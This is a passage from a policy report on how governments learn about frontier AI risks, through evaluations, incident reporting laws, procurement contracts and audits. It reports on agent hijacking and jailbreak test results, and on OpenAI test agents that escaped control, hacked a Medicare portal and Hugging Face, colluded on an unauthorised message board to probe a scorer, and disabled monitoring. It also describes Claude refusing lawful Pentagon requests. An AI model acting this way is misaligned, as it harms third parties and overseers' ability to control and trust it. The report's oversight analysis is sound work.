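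CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email. Agents using R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or handed over users' login details. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

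These results would help an agency decide whether to let staff build agents on DeepSeek's models. The ratio of 12 is less informative than the underlying rates. It could mean 12% against 1% or 48% against 4%, and a buyer might react differently to each. The evaluation also had a political purpose. The administration had told CAISI to assess Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof of American leadership. This gave readers a reason to check the work, which they could do because CAISI published it and the models were public. They can't check newer evaluations, because CAISI no longer publishes them.

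The tests don't show who uses DeepSeek's models or what problems those users have had. DeepSeek's own app may also have different filters from the downloaded copies.

An institute can also test a closed model by paying for access like any other customer, although the developer may recognise the account. Repeating the tests every month could reveal changes that the developer hasn't announced, but small changes are hard to detect. If the institute uses 200 new requests each time and the model's refusal rate falls from 90% to 84%, the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

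### What companies and outsiders notice

Developers can study real use on a larger scale than any institute can. Anthropic's Clio tool uses a model to summarise and group conversations, so that staff see patterns without reading individual chats. In 2025, OpenAI published a study of how people use ChatGPT. Rao and colleagues note that Clio cannot show for certain why someone made a request. A question about nerve agents may come from a student or from someone planning a poisoning, and officials who see only the published categories have even less information about intent.

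Threat reports cover only misuse that a company has detected and decided to make public. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic described how a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic had banned the accounts and informed victims and the authorities. A test before release could have shown that the model could help with such attacks, but not that this group would carry them out. Some security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical details defenders needed to check it or look for the same attackers.

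Customers can also report problems. A bank may discover that an agent has paid the wrong supplier, even though the payment looks normal in the developer's logs. But customers may not know whether the model, their own software or an employee caused the mistake, and many won't report it if reporting takes long. California's SB 53 requires the state to let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the law's definition would exclude nearly everything a typical customer might notice.

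In 2026 journalists and independent researchers uncovered several incidents that developers had not disclosed. That spring, OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is a narrower claim than the employees' claim. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company also said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI also acknowledged its agents' intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had made it public.

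Governments that rely on the press hear more about dramatic AI failures than ordinary ones. A participant in NIST's workshops observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A swarm of agents that takes over a website is more newsworthy than a chatbot that gives mediocre tax advice.

On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing unexpected model behaviour, along with six reports. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to disclose simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but it set no fixed timetable for complex ones. The attack on Hugging Face would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on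 unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore has no deadline for the incidents that governments would most urgently want to hear about. OpenAI warns that its six reports are not evidence of how often models misbehave. It is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### The cybersecurity clearinghouse

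Executive Order 14409 may give the government another source of information. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days, until 2 July 2026, to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with several other agencies. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. According to the White House text, the clearinghouse should coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real, and help decide which to fix first.

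Suppose three banks use AI models to scan the same accounting program, and each finds the same flaw. Without coordination, the program's maintainers would have to check three reports. The clearinghouse could combine them, confirm the flaw and help distribute the repair. The need for this coordination is growing because models can find flaws faster than people can fix them. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 new flaws in Firefox, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

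The clearinghouse deals with flaws in software, not the behaviour of models. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. A clearinghouse could help other companies repair such a flaw without learning that escaped agents had found it, because the order has no provision for reporting how a model discovered or used a vulnerability.

Some companies may hesitate to take part because a list of unrepaired flaws is very valuable to an attacker. The National Security Agency, which helps run the clearinghouse, also gathers foreign intelligence and can have reasons to keep a flaw secret. The order has no rule for resolving that conflict and doesn't require the clearinghouse to publish anything about its work.

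### What counts as an incident

Each of these sources depends on someone choosing to investigate or report. The laws in California, New York and the EU make some reports compulsory, and the EU's Code of Practice adds deadlines for companies that sign it.

| Rule | What counts | Who reports to whom | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
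| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Essentially the same as California | Frontier developers to the new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident or has reason to believe one occurred |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Developers of models with systemic risk to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
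| EU Code of Practice | The same as the AI Act, plus serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model | Signatories to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The company becomes aware that its model was involved |

The American definitions leave out most of what went wrong in 2026. If an agent escapes its developer's control and breaks into a government database, the event doesn't count as a loss-of-control incident unless someone dies or is injured. The clause on deception might apply instead. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press. To apply the clause to such a case, California would have to establish that a model used deception and that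 the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The EU Code is better suited to cyberattacks, and it also requires updates every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident. But the dispute over whether EU rules cover models still in testing affects the two best-documented cases of 2026. In both, OpenAI was using agents internally, but they damaged other people's systems.

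### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament.

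The attack on Hugging Face prompted OpenAI's security team to review billions of training and evaluation runs, and by 12 August the team had documented the breach. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

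The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the dates as 18 June and 10 September, which are 84 days apart. The first is an American date and the second an Australian one, so the gap is 83 days when both are counted in a single time zone. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays the company's statement, OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating before it sent a detailed account, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

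OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 in the morning to an inbox for tips from the public, which Services Australia staff checked once a day. They saw it almost 36 hours later, just before a weekend, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that the agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity, the same day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email. Services Australia already had a security centre that worked round the clock, so sending the email there would have saved at least a day.

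### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face revealed that somebody using powerful autonomous AI had broken in, and it reported the attack to the police, according to MyJoyOnline. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, and apparently OpenAI did not either until 20 July, when it traced them to its own tests. OpenAI announced this the next day. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites sources who also put the delay at about a week. OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

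METR, the non-profit tester, published an independent investigation on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. In principle, an automatic alert for contact between isolated agents could have gone off at the first message.

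News reports described the agents as looking for the answers to a hacking exam. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have been enough to prevent the attack, and something similar could happen in other tests that score agents automatically. Officials could not have learned this from the victim, because METR's conclusion depends on records that only OpenAI had.

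### What the deadlines would have changed

The following dates hold if both cases were reportable, all three deadlines applied, and each deadline ran from when OpenAI knew of its agents' role. The Medicare dates are Australian. The EU AI Act is missing because "without undue delay" can't be converted into a date.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 19 June | 11–13 July |
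| OpenAI knew | By 12 August | 20 July |
| New York's 72 hours end | 15 August | 23 July |
| The EU Code's five days end | 17 August | 25 July |
| California's 15 days end | 27 August | 4 August |
| OpenAI gave notice | 10 September, to Services Australia | 21 July, to the public |

OpenAI would have missed all three deadlines in the Medicare case. Of the 83 days, up to 54 passed before its security team documented the breach and at least 29 afterwards. New York's rule would have cut the 29 days to three, but the total could still have been 57. None of the rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, since the reports go to officials in California, New York and Brussels.

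In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's announcement came before every deadline, but the victim still had to detect the attack, stop it and warn the public without knowing where it came from. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers the incident could not have helped, however short it was. The EU Code's deadline would have started only when OpenAI became aware that its own model was involved, not when it first read about the attack.

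A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can reward the company for not looking. OpenAI uncovered the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs, and each reportable incident it found that way would have started a deadline. A developer could have avoided those deadlines by never reviewing its old runs.

Lawmakers could instead count the reporting deadline from when a reasonably careful company would have discovered the incident. American health privacy rules already treat data breaches this way. Regulators and companies would argue about what reasonable care means for billions of agent runs, so it would help to specify some of it in advance, for example by requiring developers to keep agents' logs for a year and check them for outside intrusions within a week. Every incident report could also give the dates of both the event and its discovery, so that regulators could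 see which companies are slow to detect problems even if they report them promptly. The EU Code does a little to encourage detection by asking signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news stories and research papers.

The drawback of a short deadline is that early reports are often incomplete. OpenAI, for example, later added that its agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. A brief first notice followed by corrections would warn the victim early and give investigators time.

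### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes as the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety measures and of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and pay money. No court has yet tested the allegations.

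The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reports that this is more than the company has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found. Bonta has also called these 80 cases "cyber incidents", but losing control of an agent is not necessarily a cyber incident, since an agent can ignore its instructions without attacking anybody. Without details of each case, outsiders cannot tell how many resembled the attack on Hugging Face.

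In September, Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company has not answered detailed questions about the incidents. According to The Vanguard USA, which relays an account of the complaint, OpenAI responded with little more than public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

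OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems also hacked into places they shouldn't have. This supports his complaint that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI, but it doesn't answer the claim that the company withheld information.

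A court can order a company to produce documents and punish it for refusing, which gives Bonta a stronger tool than an institute has. But lawsuits are slow, and a company that expects one has a reason to write down less. The number of incidents might never have become known if OpenAI had not kept records and searched them.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has a system for learning about mistakes from people who might otherwise hide them. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

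The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began receiving the reports. The FAA still pays for the system.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what happened. Analysts there read it, call the person if they need more detail, and then remove the names. They send alerts about urgent hazards and put many of the anonymous accounts in a public database. If someone reports a mistake to NASA within ten days and the FAA later finds out about it another way, the FAA can still record a violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or anyone who has broken the rules in the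 previous five years.

Parts of aviation's reporting system would suit AI well. An engineer who had accidentally given an agent internet access could report the mistake to a body with no power to punish anyone, and that body could warn other developers within days. It could also collect near misses, which SB 53 mostly leaves out. Aviation's reports, like OpenAI's six, are voluntary, so they can reveal a new danger but not how common it is.

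The immunity is harder to copy. It protects individuals from punishment for honest mistakes, but companies make the most important decisions about AI testing, such as how closely to monitor agents. Immunity for those decisions would have the same drawback as a safe harbour, so lawmakers could protect employees who report and leave the company liable. Pilots also know that controllers or other crews may have seen their mistake, or that radar may have recorded it, so they have reason to report it first. A developer may have the only record of what its agents did, and immunity gives it little reason to report if it doesn't expect anyone to find out.

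Airlines must report accidents and serious incidents immediately, and a separate federal board investigates them whether or not the airline agrees. For AI, California's SB 53 imposes a narrow version of this reporting duty, but the United States has no equivalent of the board. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was the closest equivalent, but it needed OpenAI's cooperation.

It would also be difficult to keep AI incident reports anonymous. NASA receives more than 100,000 reports a year from a very large industry, so removing a pilot's name usually hides the pilot's identity. Few companies work at the frontier of AI, and a useful description of an incident would often include the kind of model, the size of the test and how the agents got out. Competitors could probably guess the company from those details, and its managers could guess which engineer wrote the report.

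## What governments learn as buyers of AI systems

An agency can require information about an AI system as a condition of buying it, without waiting for a new law. This matters most in the United States, where no federal statute in force requires developers to report on frontier models. A purchasing officer awarding a large contract can insist on test results that CAISI can only request.

The buyer can also enforce the agreement by withholding payment or ending the contract. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that bills the government while knowingly hiding a serious breach can owe three times the government's loss.

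### What a contract can ask for

An agency can learn what the supplier already knows about a product by reading the supplier's test results. These are most useful when they cover the version on sale and tasks similar to the agency's own, since a model with excellent mathematics scores may still misread a benefit claim. An agency with a right of inspection can also run its own tests.

Once staff start using the system, the agency needs logs that show what people asked, what the model answered and which tools it used. It also needs to be told quickly about incidents such as data theft or the hijacking of an agent. Contract terms on data use determine whether the supplier may train models on the agency's documents, and so how much the supplier learns about the agency.

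The agency also needs the supplier to tell it when the system changes. Suppose it buys CaseHelper, a tool that summarises benefit claims. In January, staff check it on 500 claims and find mistakes in ten, or 2%. In April the supplier replaces the model inside CaseHelper with a cheaper one that makes mistakes in 6% of claims, but the tool's name, screen and price stay the same. At 10,000 claims a month, staff now get 600 faulty summaries instead of 200, while the agency's records still show that the tool passed its test.

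### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the US government, issued a contract clause on 28 September 2026 that deals with this problem. The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a change to GSA's purchasing rules that applies straight away, with formal rulemaking to follow.

GSA's AI contracting clause covers contracts where a large language model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It doesn't normally cover a contractor's own back-office use of AI. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) describe the main rights to information.

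| What the agency gets | When |
|---|---|
| Notice that the contractor will add or replace a model | 30 days before the change |
| Notice that a developer is discontinuing a model | 5 business days after the developer tells the contractor |
| Notice of a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers worse | Within 7 days |
| Notice of a material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours of the contractor's actual knowledge |
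| Notice of a security incident that may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates |
| A summary of the steps the system records, and an audit trail | While the system is in use |

CaseHelper's supplier would have had to warn the agency in March. But developers also retrain models without renaming them, and it is less clear that this counts as replacing a model. The seven-day rule might then apply, but only if someone notices that the answers have become materially worse.

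The agency could check the model itself. Under the clause, the government may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. If staff reran the same 500 claims every month, they would see mistakes rise from ten to about 30, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. The test costs little to run, but someone has to keep the claims and remember to use them.

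The right to logs is limited. The contractor has to summarise only the steps that the system records, so if the system records little, the summary will contain little. Metadata and logs also fall outside the clause's definition of data outputs, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The government therefore can't use its ownership of government data to obtain the supplier's technical logs, which may hold the first signs of an attack.

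GSA narrowed the duty to report incidents after companies commented on its June draft. The draft covered any incident affecting a contractor that handled government data. The final clause covers incidents that affect a model used in the contract and may put government data at risk. Under this clause, an agency might have no right to be told if the model it uses escaped from the developer's test environment and attacked a bank, even though the agency would have good reason to ask whether its own copy could do the same.

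### The White House budget office's rules

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issued two memoranda telling agencies how to use AI (M-25-21) and how to buy it (M-25-22). The second discourages agencies from becoming locked in to one supplier.

M-25-21 has stricter rules for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect, for example on someone's access to a job. Agencies must follow minimum practices for these uses, including testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, or seek a waiver from their chief AI officer. Agencies need information from suppliers to test these systems, so the rules indirectly require companies to provide it.

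A third memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It implements President Trump's order against "woke AI" and requires agencies to put "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" into new contracts for language models. Agencies should treat compliance as material to payment and may end a contract if a supplier refuses to correct a known breach, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

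The Pentagon issued templates for applying these rules in October 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that suppliers may have to provide model documentation and usage policies and, depending on the risk, information about training, evaluations, moderation and safeguards. Suppliers have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that appears to break the principles.

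The memorandum's request for information may be the broadest in federal AI purchasing, and its purpose is to detect political bias. Some of the answers would have other uses. For instance, a description of a model's filters would help an official worried about biological weapons. But a supplier could probably satisfy the memorandum with tests of political neutrality and leave out the results of its tests for dangerous abilities.

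### Lists of what agencies use

Civilian agencies must also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. By April 2026, they had reported 3,611 uses in 41 submissions, as Felt and Pan (2026) note in *Governance of AI*. They classed 445 of these, about 12%, as high-impact. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to list their individual uses.

The count of high-impact systems depends on how agencies read the definition. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, has told agencies that software that screens résumés is generally not high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record, according to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* (2026). This is sensible if the official does the review, but one with 300 applications to read in an afternoon may rely mostly on the software, and the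 agency could report both cases the same way.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found serious gaps in earlier inventories. In December 2023 it reported that 15 of the 20 agencies with AI uses to list had submitted incomplete or inaccurate information. In a separate audit, it found that one of the two cybersecurity uses in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory wasn't AI. Both audits predate the current rules, so they can't show how complete the 3,611 entries are.

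Even an accurate inventory goes out of date. If an agency filed its entry for CaseHelper in January, readers might not learn about April's new model until the following year. Agencies may also lack records to check later. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Agencies must keep material they rely on in decisions or circulate to others, but they can discard unused query results, as FedScoop explains in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. The results staff are most likely to discard include useless answers, which an investigator looking for a model's faults would want to see.

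The UK publishes fewer records than the US, but they are more detailed. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, compulsory for central government departments since 2024, departments explain what a tool does, who supplied it, how it affects decisions, what data it uses and what risks staff have considered. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact directly with the public, so it omits much of the internal software that a US inventory would list.

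British departments have been slow to publish records. In March 2025, MPs on the Public Accounts Committee reported that the website had only 33 that January, almost a year after the requirement was announced. A researcher would learn more about a single tool from its British record than from a typical American entry, but could not have used the 33 records to estimate how much AI the government was running.

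### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses". When the company still refused, the government declared it a supply-chain risk in March 2026 under two laws. The Pentagon could then remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department.

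Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens privacy. A promise to obey the law would not have resolved the disagreement about surveillance, because some mass surveillance may be lawful. For example, American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 bans the use of AI for unlawful surveillance (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*), but that ban does not cover lawful surveillance.

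The Pentagon argued mainly that commanders need to be able to rely on software to perform lawful tasks. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary, says the court record describes Claude refusing requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Neither of Anthropic's two limits obviously covers these tasks, so the refusals probably came from the model's general safeguards. Anthropic later fixed the problems, but officials still worried that the company might impose new restrictions on Claude.

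Two courts have reached different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful because the statute concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example" of the company (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her ruling remains in effect.

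On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The statute in that case covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

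Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he didn't give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because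 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon has a good argument for not buying a tool that may refuse lawful orders. It is less clear why declining to buy one required a designation that also affects other companies' choice of software. Anthropic disputed in court that the designation was the only reasonable option.

The ruling could also make contractors less open. Under M-26-04, agencies ask suppliers for their usage policies, but Anthropic lost Pentagon business over limits it had stated openly. Another developer might accept "all lawful uses" in its contract but still train its model to avoid certain tasks. The Pentagon would then discover the limit when the model refused. If anyone found out, the developer could be in a much worse legal position than Anthropic, which gives the buyer some protection.

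The dispute also affected civilian purchasing for a while. GSA's first draft clause, published in March, would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA had dropped this provision by June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

### When the government knows more than the developer

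In classified work, the government holds the logs that a developer would normally have. The developer may not know which operation its model is supporting, what officials have asked the model, or what happened because of its answers.

Anthropic made Claude Gov, a separate version of Claude, for national security work. The government at first claimed that the company could manipulate it after deployment, but abandoned the claim during the case, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court relied instead on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. A developer that can't access a deployed model probably can't monitor it either.

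This puts the developer in the position governments are usually in. Anthropic could write a ban on mass surveillance into a contract, but would have struggled to detect a breach. This is again a problem of hidden action, but now the government's actions are hidden from the developer. PJ Media describes a disagreement over a sensitive overseas military operation that deepened the Pentagon's doubts about Claude. A developer may appear to be interfering if it asks what its model did in such an operation, but it cannot know whether the customer respected its terms without asking.

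Anthropic knew much more than the Pentagon about how it had trained Claude and what earlier tests had found, but the Pentagon knew how the model performed on real intelligence work, which Anthropic could not reproduce without classified material. When Claude refused legitimate requests, Anthropic needed the government to describe the problem before it could fix it.

Secrecy may therefore leave both the government and the developer with worse information about safety. If a model invented a detail in an intelligence report, the developer could not correct the cause unless officials described the error, and other customers might keep using a model with the same flaw. The government could send the developer an account of the failure with names and places removed. It could also let a few of the developer's security-cleared employees examine samples, or ask an independent inspector to confirm that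 officials are obeying the contract. These arrangements would reveal something about secret work, so the government would have to weigh that disclosure against the benefit of a safer model.

### How far purchasing power goes

As buyers, governments learn only about the systems that developers sell. A contract for a chatbot gives an agency no right to know about a more capable model that the developer's researchers use internally, or about next year's training run. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the company was using the agent for its own research, so a government contract for ChatGPT would not have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

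GSA can make its clause override a supplier's commercial terms because few companies want to lose the federal government as a customer. A town council that needs 40 chatbot accounts will usually have to accept the standard terms, which the supplier may be free to change. Councils could ask for more if they bought together, or a national government could negotiate terms that councils could also use.

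Many agencies don't buy directly from the developer. One company may train the model, a second host it and a third build the product that the agency buys. The seller remains responsible for complying with the GSA clause, but as Legal 500 points out, it may depend on the developer to learn about incidents and changes. The Pentagon's templates allow for differences in the information available, depending on the seller's relationship to the developer.

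GSA requires contractors to pass the clause's duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had asked for this approach. Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer, wrote that obligations should follow the data and "not the model's authorship", as quoted by Will. This spares a developer that publishes a model and never learns who uses it. But a developer that licenses its model to a hosting company and never handles government data may also have no duties to the agency, even though only that developer knows how it trained the model. The company selling to the agency could still require this information in its own contract with the developer, if the developer needed the sale enough to agree.

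Dependence on a supplier can weaken a buyer's position over time. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies at $1 for the first year. By May 2026, the General Services Administration's agreements with AI companies had more than 3.4 million users across government, according to FedScoop. Officials who publicly criticised one of these products would also be criticising their own department's decision to use it, and might have to find a replacement for thousands of colleagues.

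There is little direct evidence that this has kept agencies quiet. The Pentagon was willing to remove a supplier whose model it was already using, though because of the supplier's restrictions rather than a danger in the product. The GSA clause makes switching suppliers easier by requiring contractors to export government data in open or standard formats. An agency that switched would still have to test the new product and retrain its staff, and it would lose what it had learned about the old one's mistakes.

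## Auditors hired by developers

If a developer allows it, an outside auditor can examine its records, staff and models, including the models it keeps for its own researchers, which a purchase contract doesn't cover. In September 2026 six large American technology companies promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. But the developer usually picks the auditor, who usually has no duty to tell the government anything.

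### How an audit differs from an evaluation

An evaluation examines the model, while an audit examines whether the company has followed a rule or lived up to a claim. If a developer's policy is to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before staff may use it, an evaluator would run the tests. An auditor would pick from a list of the models staff used last year and compare each one's test date with its date of first use. The company could fail this audit even if every model were harmless.

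The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction. Some outside assessors check how a developer carried out its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Others apply their own methods. When OpenAI released GPT-5, for example, it had outside teams test the model for abilities such as deception and offensive hacking. OpenAI calls this kind of work open-ended testing. These tests could find dangers the company had missed, but they could not show whether it had kept its promises.

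### An audit of a risk report

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has published several reviews that come close to an audit. In one, it checked the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and development, the risk that AI systems speed up the building of more powerful AI. Anthropic's rewritten safety policy relies on risk reports like this one in place of its old pledge to pause, so a badly argued report would weaken the whole policy.

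The reviewers saw more than the public did. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, they had a version of the report that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had also interviewed key employees for a pilot review in 2025.

METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The reviewers added that the argument left out the possibility of AI research speeding up a great deal before it was fully automated. These objections do not show that the risk was high, since the report's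 conclusion could still be true.

METR published the review on 8 May 2026, so officials could read it when everyone else did, but they did not get the five missing passages. METR had no power to make Anthropic withdraw its conclusion or restrict a model. The review could still pressure Anthropic to argue better next time, and METR went on to review two sections of the company's August report.

### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

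In the simplest arrangement, the developer chooses an auditor, pays the fee and decides each year whether to renew the contract. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

A state can license auditors, which lets it exclude incompetent ones and punish dishonest ones. But if developers still choose and pay their auditors, an auditor can attract customers by being easy to satisfy. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities.

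An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, often on the company's computers, and so can follow up a suspicion without waiting for the company to send another document. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for a government regulator, which can order the bank to change course if the examiner finds reckless lending.

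Some embedded evaluators take no payment from the developer. METR's *Featured Research* says that the organisation accepts no compensation for its assessments, although companies provide access and tokens (credit for running their models). METR therefore has no fee to protect by being lenient. But it still needs the developer's permission to return, and may be reluctant to risk losing that permission because its reputation depends on seeing unreleased models.

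### The White House accord

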